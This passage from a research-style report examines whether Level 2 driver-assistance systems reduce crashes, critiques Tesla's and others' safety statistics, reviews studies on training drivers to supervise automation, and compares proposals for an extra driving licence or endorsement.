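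She counted only crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent, in which the driver hit the vehicle ahead or left the lane unintentionally. She limited the main analysis to motorway-type roads, where drivers mostly use these systems. As a check, she repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where the systems do little and few drivers turn them on. If Level 2 was preventing the crashes, its advantage should largely disappear on those roads.

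The table gives crashes per mile for cars with Level 2 divided by crashes per mile for cars with crash avoidance only. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Cars and type of crash | Motorway-type roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
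| BMW and Mini, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans with the Level 2 system had lower crash rates on motorways, but their advantage was at least as large on slow roads, so something other than the system probably explains it. Better headlights are one possible explanation. The difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark, and IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with the Level 2 system were more likely to have the better-rated headlights. Buyers who paid extra for the system may also have been more careful drivers.

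The NTSB summarises this study as showing that Level 2 did not lower crash rates. The Nissans with Level 2 did have lower rates, but Cicchino found no good reason to credit the system for the difference. She could not compare rear-end crashes for the BMWs because the cars with Level 2 also had a more capable version of automatic emergency braking.

By contrast, emergency braking alone cut the Nissans' rear-end crashes on motorways by about half. An earlier analysis of insurance claims by the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's insurer-funded sister organization, found a similar pattern. Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, with no further drop among those that also had Level 2. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

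That may be right, but the study could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. Like PARTS, Cicchino did not know whether the system was on when a car crashed, and many drivers rarely use it. In one field trial, Volvo drivers had Level 2 on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. In another group, 28% of owners of General Motors cars with Super Cruise never used it.

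If crash risk is spread evenly over those miles, the ratio that a study like this would measure is

measured ratio = 1 − u × (1 − r)

where u is the share of miles with the system on, and r is the crash rate with it on divided by the rate with it off. Suppose BMW drivers used their system for 20% of motorway miles. If it prevented every lane-departure crash while it was on, then r = 0 and the measured ratio would be 0.80. If it made such crashes 80% more likely, the ratio would be 1.16. Both figures are within the BMW confidence interval, so on this assumption the study can't distinguish a perfect system from a rather dangerous one.

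Cicchino acknowledges other limits. The mileage figures covered all roads together, so the comparison would be skewed if owners with Level 2 drove more on motorways than others did. There were few crashes, with only 69 motorway lane departures among Nissans with Level 2. All the systems were early designs that required hands on the wheel. Newer ones may do better, or their drivers may pay less attention.

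A few other studies are similarly inconclusive. Leslie and colleagues compared the motorway crash risk of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise and found no meaningful difference. LeBlanc and colleagues found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving in similar conditions, which suggests that the system may keep cars out of some risky situations.

Even a very good Level 2 system for motorways could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States. If drivers used the system for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of police-reported crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

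### Why Tesla files most of the crash reports

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. The rule covers crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. The next two carmakers had filed 99 and 60, and most of the rest had filed fewer than 32 each.

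Much of this gap comes from how the companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, which accounts for 83% of the company's reports. Ford's data programmes don't transmit whether an airbag has gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. It had filed 35 reports by the end of 2025. Ford probably never hears about some crashes involving its cars.

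The NTSB's percentages allow a rough adjustment. If we exclude all makers' reports that began with automatically transmitted data, Tesla would have about 420 of the remaining 740, or 57%. This adjustment is imperfect because Tesla would have learned about some of the excluded crashes in another way. Still, it suggests that automatic reporting accounts for a good part of the imbalance, but not all of it.

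The rest could mean that Tesla's system is more dangerous, or that people use it more. The reports don't show which is true, because NHTSA does not require companies to state how many miles their customers drive with Level 2 on. A report also doesn't mean that the system caused the crash. A crash in which another car hits a Tesla from behind would count if the Tesla needed towing. Ranking makers by number of reports therefore mostly makes companies look safer if they don't know about crashes involving their cars.

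### Tesla's own figures

Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, Electrek reported in 2026. By that measure, it is about eight times as safe. The table's figures for manually driven Teslas are a few months older and come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

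| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Multiple of the US average |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, supervised system on | 5.3 million | 8.0 |
| Tesla, manual, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 3.3 |
| Tesla, manual, without those features | 855,000 | 1.3 |
| Average US driver | 660,000 | 1.0 |

When a person drives a Tesla with features such as automatic emergency braking, the car already goes more than three times as far between major collisions as the average, by Tesla's count (second row). The supervised system can therefore account for at most the remaining factor of 2.4 in the headline figure.

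Tesla's comparison with the US average has several problems. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that draws on a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objects that Tesla counted its own crashes by airbag deployments but national crashes by whether a vehicle was towed. Crashes that require a tow include many milder ones, so counting them makes the average driver look worse. The office adds that federal data on airbag deployments were available. Tesla defends its choice as the closest match among the government's crash databases. It also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the average driver look better than they are.

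The cars are not comparable either. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car in Tesla's comparison is more than 12 years old. Many cars that old lack automatic emergency braking, so almost any new car would have an advantage over them.

Road type can distort the result just as much. Interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes. A system with no effect on safety would therefore seem 2.6 times as safe as average driving if drivers used it only on interstates. Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for motorway driving and found a smaller gap between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

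Tesla now publishes separate crash figures for motorways and other roads, but the US average it gives for each is an estimate. The government data it uses are not broken down this way, so Tesla assumed that the average driver's crashes are split between the two road types in the same proportions as crashes in manually driven Teslas.

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids most of these objections. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence file for European approval, compares the supervised system with manual driving in Teslas with active safety features during 2025. With the supervised system, the rate of major collisions was 69% lower on main roads other than motorways, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local streets. These figures are the best evidence in Tesla's favour, and they are unlikely to be due to chance because they cover nearly 2 billion miles of supervised driving.

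They still don't show that the system caused the difference. According to the file, Tesla could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may affect when drivers choose to turn the system on. The file describes the results as associations, not estimates of cause and effect. Tesla's public safety page, by contrast, calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

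Tesla counts a crash against the supervised system only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before. If the car gets into trouble and the driver takes control eight seconds before a crash, the crash counts as manual driving. This lowers the system's crash rate and raises the rate for manual driving. NHTSA's 30-second window would catch such cases, though it would also include some crashes that had nothing to do with the system. Outsiders can't tell how much this affects the comparison without knowing how many crashes happened 5 to 30 seconds after the system was turned off.

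The senators also note in their letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. This could hide some of the worst crashes, but it should also affect manually driven Teslas, so it's a weaker objection to the comparison within Tesla's fleet.

Tesla's European figures look even better. EVWire (2026) reports no collisions in 41.9 million kilometres of supervised motorway driving in five countries between 10 April and 26 July 2026. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres. At that rate, the supervised cars would have been expected to have eight or nine collisions, and the probability of their having none is about 1 in 5,000.

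So luck is a poor explanation for the European rate, but drivers' choices about when to use the system could explain it, and so could novelty. Nearly all of these drivers had used the system for less than four months, and in several of the attention studies described earlier, drivers supervised a new system closely at first and relaxed later. The European rate may rise as these drivers get used to the system.

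All of Tesla's rates describe the car and its driver together. Drivers lower the collision rate for supervised driving when they brake for something the car has missed. The figure of 5.3 million miles between collisions, if accurate, therefore reflects supervision as people currently practise it, including their lapses. It doesn't show how far the same car would go between collisions if its driver watched less.

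### What a fair comparison would need

Carmakers could answer many of these objections by publishing more data. The senators want NHTSA to make them report miles driven, number of vehicles, crash severity, road type and driving conditions, along with the method behind any public safety claim. The NTSB wants every new car with Level 2 to record whether the system was on and what alerts it gave, and to notify the maker automatically after a serious crash. Researchers could then compare driving with and without Level 2 in the same model, on the same kind of road, at the same time of day and in the same weather, using one definition of a crash for both groups.

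Even that would not account for why the driver turned the system on. The Utah study dealt with this by barring drivers from using the system on randomly chosen days. A carmaker could run a larger randomized trial by offering the system to a random half of willing owners. Suppose each group had 5,000 cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, and the owners with the system used it nearly all the time. At Tesla's claimed rates, the group without the system would have about 23 major collisions in a year and the group with it about 9, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Real owners would use the system less, so the trial would need more cars, but Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States.

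To test the licensing proposal, researchers would also have to assign some owners at random to extra training and then compare crashes between trained and untrained drivers, with the system on in both groups. If the licence is meant to let people pay less attention, the trial would have to let the trained drivers do so on public roads. A regulator is unlikely to allow that without strong evidence that training works.

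## What does training change in how drivers supervise?

Nobody has yet run a trial comparing crashes between trained and untrained Level 2 drivers. Researchers have instead studied outcomes that are easier to measure, such as quiz scores, reaction times and glances away from the road. Training can improve some of these without changing others. For example, a driver may learn that the car can fail to detect a stopped lorry but still brake late for one, or may brake quickly in a test after an hour of looking at a phone.

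The distinction matters for a licence that would let people watch less. Knowing the system's limits might help drivers choose safer moments to look away, and practice in taking over might help them recover faster when they look up. But the licence would replace sustained attention, while most researchers who train drivers are trying to increase it.

### Learning the system's limits

Owners learn a fair amount about a system's limits just by driving. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. They took the same test six times over six months, marking 20 statements true or false and predicting what the car would do in three traffic scenes. Their scores rose, mainly because they learned more about what the system could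 not do.

Thirty of them then drove a simulator through situations that adaptive cruise control handles badly. Their test scores did not predict how well they responded. In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, drivers who understood adaptive cruise control poorly reacted more slowly than well-informed drivers to some of its failures, or did not react at all.

The two results may be compatible. In the earlier experiment, the researchers used screening and training to create one group that understood the system well and another that did not. The 30 owners probably differed less in understanding, and a sample that small could easily miss a modest link. Training may help a driver a good deal when it corrects a serious misunderstanding, but add little when it only supplies more facts.

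Training seems to teach the facts faster than ownership. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey's *Longer-term exposure vs training* reports that six months of ownership did not bring drivers up to the level of a group given a short but thorough introduction. Experience of failures also seems to help. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) describes a simulator study that varied how many unusual situations drivers met. According to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, drivers who met rare failures as well as routine events understood adaptive cruise control better than those who met only routine events. A course could show drivers these failures in an afternoon, while owners might not meet them for years.

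Whether the course needs a simulator is less clear. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used such systems. One group read extracts from owners' manuals, another read an illustrated summary on a tablet, and the rest practised eight situations in a simulator, including fog, a stationary vehicle and a lane closed with traffic cones. The tablet group's quiz scores improved most.

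In real traffic afterwards, the tablet group also switched on lane-keeping 1.4 times as often as the manual group, and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues regard this as safer engagement, partly because these drivers also recognised more situations that called for manual control. But the number of activations doesn't show where the drivers were looking or how well they supervised the systems.

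Training can also do harm, depending on what it emphasises. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) told half of their 90 participants that a car's system was called "AutonoDrive" and gave them an upbeat briefing on what it could do. They told the other half that the same system was called "DriveAssist". Government Technology reports that information stressing convenience and capabilities, while playing down limits, inflated people's expectations. A carmaker that trains its own customers has an incentive to give the upbeat version.

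Even accurate knowledge may not change how much owners rely on the car. In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) reports a survey of North American drivers in which knowing more about specific capabilities affected trust among people who had never used the systems but had no significant effect among owners. Owners had their own experience to go on, and in most of it the car had worked.

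### The Hi-Drive courses

The largest recent attempt to train ordinary drivers in Europe was part of Hi-Drive, an EU-funded research project that Volkswagen coordinated. *Outcomes of the educational campaign and driver training* (Beckmann, Fesalbon and colleagues, 2025) describes courses for more than 150 people between September 2024 and March 2025. Motoring clubs ran four of the courses at driving centres in Germany, Spain, Slovenia and Belgium, and a research institute near Würzburg ran the fifth with a driving simulator.

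The curriculum started with theory, followed by exercises on a closed track and on public roads, then a debriefing. Participants learned what each system was for, how to operate it and what its limits were. The questionnaires before and after the course tested their knowledge of adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping, automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, and covered their attitudes and willingness to use the systems. The organisers also interviewed the trainers.

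This is a reasonable way to find out whether a course is clear and people like it, but it can't show how anyone drove a month later. All participants took the course, so there was no untrained group to show whether the answers would have changed anyway, for instance because people had seen the questions before.

Greater willingness to use a system isn't necessarily a good result of training. Beckmann and colleagues cite a study by Kim, Song and Doerzaph (2020) of 50 drivers who had used a Level 2 system for a year. Drivers had been misusing the system in 57% of the safety-critical events that involved it, for example by doing something else or taking their hands off the wheel. Those with a more positive attitude were more likely to misuse it. The study doesn't show that this attitude caused the misuse, but a trainer who wants drivers to supervise shouldn't treat it as a sign of success.

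### Practising the takeover

Researchers at the University of Nottingham tested training for taking back control from the car. Emily Shaw developed a checklist called CHAT, short for "check, assess, takeover", which works like the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" routine that British learners memorise. The experiment covered Level 3 automation, so drivers were allowed to do something else until the car issued a takeover request.

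The RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) reports on a simulator study funded by the foundation, a British motoring research charity. Two groups of experienced drivers had 15 minutes of self-directed training before using the simulator. One group went through a narrated presentation that included the checklist, and the other read a document based on the manual of a car with Level 2 systems.

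| After the takeover request | Checklist group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first glance at the road | 7.3 s | 21 s |
| Average time spent still glancing at the other task | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 90% | 24% |

These are large differences, although the University of Nottingham (2020) overstates the second as "almost 10 times longer", when 11.2 is about six times 1.8. Part of the gap may be because the manual group had read about a type of car they were not about to drive. The researchers also say the training probably motivated people to behave as it had taught them, and that a checklist alone can't replace knowledge and practice.

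The more important figure for a Level 2 driver is the 7.3 seconds that the better-trained group took, on average, to first look at the road. At 75 mph a car covers about 245 metres in that time, nearly twice the stopping distance calculated earlier. If the system failed silently, no request would prompt the driver to start the checklist.

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of practice from that of instruction, again at Level 3. They divided 48 new drivers in China into three groups of 16. One group learned only the basics of operating the system. The other two also studied its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility, and one of them practised takeovers too.

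Both groups given fuller instruction looked at the road and took over sooner than the group given only the basics, so drivers could get faster without practice. The group that practised also steered more smoothly, scanned more of the scene and made fewer long glances away from the road. Trust did not differ between the groups, and Wang and colleagues suggest practice worked by improving the drivers' procedure.

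Smoother steering would help a Level 2 driver too, but only after they have noticed the problem and decided to act, and many fail at those earlier steps. On the Swedish test track, drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at because they expected the car to deal with it. Practice for Level 2 would have to include failures that the car doesn't signal, at times the driver can't predict. That is hard to arrange in a course, because people who sign up for takeover practice expect something to go wrong.

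### Limits or responsibility?

DeGuzman's simulator experiment with 40 drivers comes closer to testing attention at Level 2. Thirteen drivers watched an eight-minute video about situations where adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping might not work. Another 13 watched one of the same length about the driver's responsibility and the consequences of misusing the systems. The remaining 14 watched neither video.

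All 40 participants also had attention monitoring. An eye tracker detected when they looked away from the road. A red symbol appeared after three seconds, and beeps followed after four. The experiment therefore tested what a video adds to monitoring, and it can't show what either video would do alone.

Participants drove four short trips with the systems on. They could also do a search task on a tablet, similar to looking for a song on a car's screen, and believed they would earn a bonus for doing well at both the driving and the task. Traffic ahead forced the car to slow down eight times. In half of these events, the cruise control could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision, so the driver had to act.

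The table shows how the drivers who had watched the responsibility video compared with the others.

| Measure | Compared with no training | Compared with the video on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the tablet of 3 s or more, before any clue to a hazard | 75% fewer | 65% fewer |
| The same, once clues were visible | 84% fewer | No clear difference |
| Glances at the tablet of 2 s or more | No clear difference | No clear difference |
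| Share of time looking at the road | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Whether the driver took over | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| When the driver took over | Earlier | Earlier |
| Smallest gap to the vehicle ahead | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Drivers who watched the video on limits did no better than untrained drivers on glances or takeovers. Those who watched the responsibility video did better, but the estimated reductions are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 90% for the 75% reduction and 4% to 87% for the 65% reduction.

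The responsibility group did not clearly spend more time watching the road, but it made fewer of the longest glances away from it. The difference appeared at three seconds, when the monitoring system gave its first alert, but not at two. Some drivers may have just become better at looking up before the alert. That would still be an improvement, but drivers in the Horrey and Wickens experiment already did worse after glances longer than 1.6 seconds.

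*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and Donmez's journal article on the experiment, reports a weaker result for takeovers in a larger sample of 47 drivers. The responsibility group no longer took over faster than the untrained group, though both were faster than the group that had learned about limits. The reduction in long glances remained, at least when there was no clue to a hazard.

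The claim that responsibility training helps rests mainly on the results for long glances. DeGuzman compared the groups on more than 20 measures, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 would differ by chance. The 16 collisions were too few to analyse separately. The responsibility video showed moving footage of drivers and traffic, while the other video used still pictures, so any advantage may have come from its being more interesting. The simulated lane-keeping system steered only when the car reached the edge of the lane, so it helped less than lane centring does.

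Some effects of the training also did not carry over to new situations. Both videos mentioned vehicles changing lanes ahead. In those events, the odds that a driver prepared in advance, for example by moving a foot towards the brake, were nearly five times as high in the responsibility group as in the group with no training. Neither video covered vehicles braking ahead, and the training showed no such benefit in those events.

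Knowledge and trust did not differ significantly between the groups at the end of the session, so the video apparently changed where people looked without measurably changing what they knew. This fits the weak link between test scores and driving among the owners in Carney's study, and it counts against using a written exam as the main test for a Level 2 licence.

Teaching drivers the system's limits also had a poor result in a simulator experiment in Japan. The 55 participants had never used Level 2. All were told to monitor the road and take over when the car alerted them. One group was told only this, another also learned how the system sensed its surroundings, and a third learned about the conditions in which it might perform poorly. Each briefing took about five minutes. The car then drove itself on a motorway for 15 minutes before the vehicle ahead braked hard and the system issued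 a takeover request.

| Briefing | Trust before the briefing (0–100) | Trust after the drive | Mind-wandering during the drive (0–100) | Median takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 59 | 68 | 28 | 2.7 s |
| How the system works | 51 | 64 | 29 | 2.1 s |
| The system's limits | 52 | 72 | 39 | 2.8 s |

Trust rose in all three groups, and the briefings did not significantly affect how much it rose. Fifteen minutes of smooth driving seems to have influenced trust more than the briefings did. The group that had learned about limits reported the most mind-wandering, though this could be chance. Drivers whose trust grew more tended to report more mind-wandering, but the link was weak, accounting for only about 9% of the variation between people.

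Drivers who had learned how the system worked took over faster than those who had learned about its limits, but not significantly faster than those with basic instructions. They also spent more time looking at the car's displays. That may help when the car is about to issue an alert, as it was in this study. In a silent failure, the displays show nothing unusual, so drivers would do better to watch the road.

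Teaching limits may do so little because drivers infer from a list of bad conditions that the rest of the drive is safe. A driver who has learned to worry about fog and faded lines may relax on a clear motorway with fresh paint, where a broken-down car is just as dangerous. Teaching drivers that the whole task remains theirs would avoid this problem because it gives them no such list to check. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it directly.

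### The record of ordinary driving courses

General courses for licensed drivers have existed much longer than courses on automation, and most have done little to prevent crashes. Ker, Roberts and colleagues (2003), in *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, reviewed 24 randomised trials, mostly American and mostly of remedial courses. In the trials that counted crashes, trained drivers had 0.98 times as many as untrained drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.01. The average course probably cut crashes by no more than about 4%, and may not have cut them at all. Results were similar for lessons by post, in groups and one to one.

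Most of those drivers were on the course because of a bad record, and none was learning to supervise automation. New Level 2 owners might be more willing to learn. But the designers of those courses presumably thought them sensible, so the review is a reason not to assume that a course will reduce crashes because it seems sensible.

Training in car control has sometimes been followed by more crashes. Norway made a course on slippery roads compulsory for new drivers, and Glad (1988) found that young men who had taken it had more crashes on such roads. Katila, Keskinen and colleagues found that new drivers became more confident on slippery roads after Finland introduced a similar course, but their crashes on those roads did not fall (*Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply a decrease in safety?*, 2004).

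The usual explanation is that the courses raised confidence more than skill. Gregersen (1996), in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill*, tested this with 53 learner drivers in Sweden. One group spent half an hour practising braking and avoiding obstacles. The other spent the same time learning how unpredictable their control was in an emergency. A week later both groups performed equally well, but the group that had practised rated their skill higher.

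Skid training resembles takeover practice. In both, instructors teach people to recover from situations they would do better to avoid, and let them succeed on a safe track. Someone who has recovered control ten times in an afternoon may conclude that it is safe to look away. An experiment by Smiley and Rochford suggests a similar effect, since people drove faster after learning about anti-lock brakes and practising with them.

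In an online study that preceded the simulator experiment, DeGuzman showed people a video meant to make them more careful, then asked how training would change what they did with the systems on. Fifteen percent said they would be more likely to do other things while driving. Just under half of those specified activities that did not need their eyes, such as talking, but a few experienced users thought the technology would let them text briefly.

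Courses that work on attitudes may do better than courses in car control. Gregersen, Brehmer and Morén (1996) compared several measures in a trial with employees who drove for work at the Swedish telephone company Televerket. Group discussions, in which drivers talked about their own problems and decided what to change, reduced crashes more than driver training did. This is consistent with DeGuzman's result, though a company can keep reminding its employees in a way a licensing authority can't.

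### How long the effect lasts

In DeGuzman's simulator study, the last event came within about two hours of the video. A Level 2 owner would need the effect to last for years, even as using the car kept giving them reasons to relax.

Drivers gradually forget a system's limits if they don't encounter them. Carney and colleagues cite a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control. Their understanding improved quickly and levelled off after the fifth drive, but they became less aware of limits they had read about but not encountered. These limits matter most for safety, because a driver who regularly sees the car miss something will remember to watch for it.

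In DeGuzman's online study, participants who had just watched the video on limits were more likely than the responsibility group to say they would take over, including in situations the system should have handled. At least four weeks later, the difference was no longer significant. Only three participants had encountered any of the limits in the meantime.

The message that drivers are responsible for watching the road should be easier to remember, since it is one rule that applies everywhere and doesn't change with software updates. But remembering it may not be enough to keep drivers attentive. Most owners have already heard it, and the car's alerts repeat it, yet the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that experienced users still drive distracted more often with the systems on.

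Refresher training might help if drivers were willing to take it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) examined what would encourage them to do so. In a road test, participants drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E for 107 miles with its Level 2 system and could ignore the training materials. Half could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

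More than 80% of drivers who had the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and drivers were more likely to report using the lessons than the video or the flip-book. In focus groups, owners rejected a demonstration at the dealership and said they mostly learned by trial and error. Lessons in the car could be repeated every few months at little cost. But the foundation did not test whether the lessons improved anyone's driving, and it chose quiet stretches of road for them because a lesson is a distraction.

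### What researchers have yet to measure

None of these studies compared crash rates, and all were too small to do so reliably. If the 150 Hi-Drive participants each drove 10,000 miles a year, they would have two or three major collisions a year between them at the US average that Tesla uses, one per 660,000 miles. That is too few to show whether the course had prevented one. To have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction, researchers would need to follow more than 20,000 trained drivers and as many untrained ones for a year, and more still if they counted only crashes with the system on.

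Driver-facing cameras in hands-free cars would make it much easier to measure attention months after training. A carmaker could offer a course to a random half of consenting new owners, then compare the two halves' long glances away from the road and attention alerts after a week, six months and two years. If a difference seen after a week had disappeared by six months, that would be a strong argument against a licence that lasts for decades.

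None of these researchers tested whether trained drivers can safely watch the road less. A trial on public roads would be hard to get approved, but a simulator experiment would not put anyone at risk. Researchers could make the simulated driver-assistance system fail without warning and measure whether trained drivers who looked away for longer avoided as many crashes as untrained drivers who were watching the road.

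## What would an extra licence require, and who has proposed or tried one?

An extra licence could be as little as a few more questions in the ordinary theory test, or a special entry on the licence that a driver has to earn and can lose. A carmaker can also set its own test and keep the system switched off until the owner passes, or unlock it in stages based on how the owner has driven.

| Form | Who checks the driver | What they check | What stops an unqualified driver | How a driver could lose it |
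|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the ordinary driving test | State examiners | Knowledge | The general ban on driving without a licence | Only by losing the whole licence |
| Licence endorsement | The state, or trainers it approves | Knowledge, and skill if there is a driving part | Police checks, or a car that can read the licence | The authority removes the entry and the ordinary licence stays valid |
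| Carmaker's test | The carmaker, through an app or the car's screen | Knowledge of that one system | Software keeps the system off | The carmaker switches the system off |
| Access based on driving record | The carmaker, using data from the car | Behaviour over days or months | Software keeps some or all functions off | Automatically, if the record gets worse |

The schemes described below are all meant to make drivers better informed when they supervise the system. None of them lets drivers who pass watch the road less, so a licence that replaced attention would be a new idea. The existing schemes still give some indication of how it might work and what problems it would face.

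### Questions in the ordinary driving test

The European Union has chosen the mildest option, setting minimum requirements for driving tests in all member states through *Directive (EU) 2025/2205* (2025). Member states must write the directive into national law. It entered into force on 25 November 2025, according to ECOO's *Updated driving licence directive 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the European opticians' and optometrists' association.

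The theory test must now include questions on the "advantages, limitations and risks" of driver-assistance and automated driving systems. Candidates need to know how the systems differ, where they can be used and that some issue takeover requests. They also need to know how a system can affect their awareness and which duties they keep while it is on. The list is sensible because it covers both the systems' limits and the driver's responsibility. Emphasising responsibility was the more effective of the two in DeGuzman's experiment.

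But the directive lets each country decide the content and form of the questions, and assistance systems are one of eleven topics. If a country's test had 40 questions, weighted every topic equally and required 90% to pass, three or four questions would cover assistance systems, and a candidate could get all of them wrong and still pass. Countries may also exempt people who have already passed a theory test for another type of vehicle, such as a motorcycle.

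The practical test for cars has no item on assistance systems. Candidates must reverse, join a motorway and open the door without endangering a cyclist, but they do not have to show that they can use a Level 2 system or notice when it goes wrong.

The directive doesn't make existing drivers take the new theory test, so new questions also take a long time to reach most drivers. If people drive from age 18 to 78, with equal numbers at every age, only a sixth of drivers will have taken the new test ten years after it starts. The directive's preamble says that refresher courses can give experienced drivers practice with assistance systems, and it encourages countries to promote lifelong training.

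Audi's Australian branch called for something similar in 2019. Its director of product pricing and planning, Shawn Ticehurst, told a conference in Melbourne that the criteria for getting a licence needed to "integrate that technology" (Porter, 2019, *Driver's licence test should include Level 3 tech, says Audi*). He was thinking mainly of Level 3, and wanted drivers to be sure who is in control of the car and what the car cannot do.

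At Level 3, knowing who is responsible is difficult because responsibility changes during a trip. At Level 2, the driver is responsible the whole time, which is quick to learn. A theory test can check that a candidate has learned this, but not whether they will still act on it after a year of uneventful commuting.

### An entry on the licence

An endorsement would let the state demand more from people who want to use a Level 2 system without changing the test for everyone else. European licences already work this way for some vehicles, using numbered codes printed on the licence. Four features of the European Union's code system would be useful models:

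- **Extra training for a harder task.** Code 96 lets someone with an ordinary car licence tow a heavier trailer than usual after additional training.
- **A restriction that training can lift.** People who take their test in an automatic car may drive only automatics. To remove the restriction, they can take a further test or complete at least seven hours of training in a manual car, partly on public roads, under a scheme the state approves and supervises.
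- **An expiry date.** Code 95, for professional drivers, carries the date until which their qualification is valid.
- **A probation period.** Another code marks new drivers, who face stricter rules for at least two years.

A country could combine these. It might require seven hours of approved training for a Level 2 endorsement, make the endorsement expire after three years, and impose stricter penalties for phone use in the first two years.

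An extra licence would be harder to enforce than the licence rules for trailers or gearboxes. The directive defines a manual car by its clutch pedal or hand-operated clutch lever, which a police officer can see at the roadside. An officer can't see from outside whether a Level 2 system is on, and the driver can switch it off in a second. Nor can the officer rely on the car's equipment, since a car may have all the hardware for hands-free driving but no paid subscription.

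The directive provides for licences on mobile phones, so the car itself could in principle read the driver's licence and keep the system off if the endorsement is missing. Carmakers and licensing authorities would first have to agree on how to exchange the data, and the car would need a way to confirm that the licence belongs to the person in the driver's seat.

European countries can create their own licence codes, numbered 100 and above, but these are valid only in the country that issued them. An endorsement that drivers could use across the continent would therefore need an EU-wide code, which would require agreement on what the training should contain.

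The test is the hardest part to design. An examiner can't wait for a real silent failure, which might not happen for thousands of miles. The ordinary test has a similar problem, because an examiner in traffic can assess how candidates respond to hazards only if one turns up. The directive therefore lets countries use simulators to check this. A simulator could also simulate a Level 2 system driving towards a stopped car without warning.

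Even so, candidates would be watching for trouble, and the test would probably be too short for their attention to flag. Braking in time under those conditions shows that a driver can supervise the system, but most of the people who stop supervising after a few weeks could do that too.

### A carmaker's test before the system unlocks

XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, has had its own test since 2021. Guidehouse Insights, a consultancy, describes an update to one model, the P7, that added a system that changes lanes and takes motorway interchanges by itself. Before they could use it, owners had to go through training in the company's phone app and pass a test on what the system could do. Zhang, who writes for the electric-car site CnEVPost, reported that XPeng required the same of anyone using a parking function that memorises routes through underground car parks.

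XPeng is still promoting the idea. *China's XPeng enforces special driving test for users of autonomous cars* (Ingram, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the company wanted customers to pass a test before they could use its automated functions. The article calls this a "not driving test", which would be a misleading name for a test on any Level 2 system because the driver must still supervise it constantly.

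A test like this costs little and is difficult to avoid, because the software keeps the function off until the driver passes. It can also cover the details of one system, which a general driving test can't. For example, a test for the 2022 Mustang Mach-E could have included a question on whether the car, travelling at 70 mph, would slow for a stationary vehicle. It would not, which would have surprised many owners.

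Its main weakness is that the company running the test wants owners to pass, because it has sold them the function, perhaps by subscription, and those who fail will complain or cancel. Nothing stops the company from setting easy questions and allowing unlimited attempts. A quiz on a phone also tests only knowledge, which in the training studies was weakly related to how people drove.

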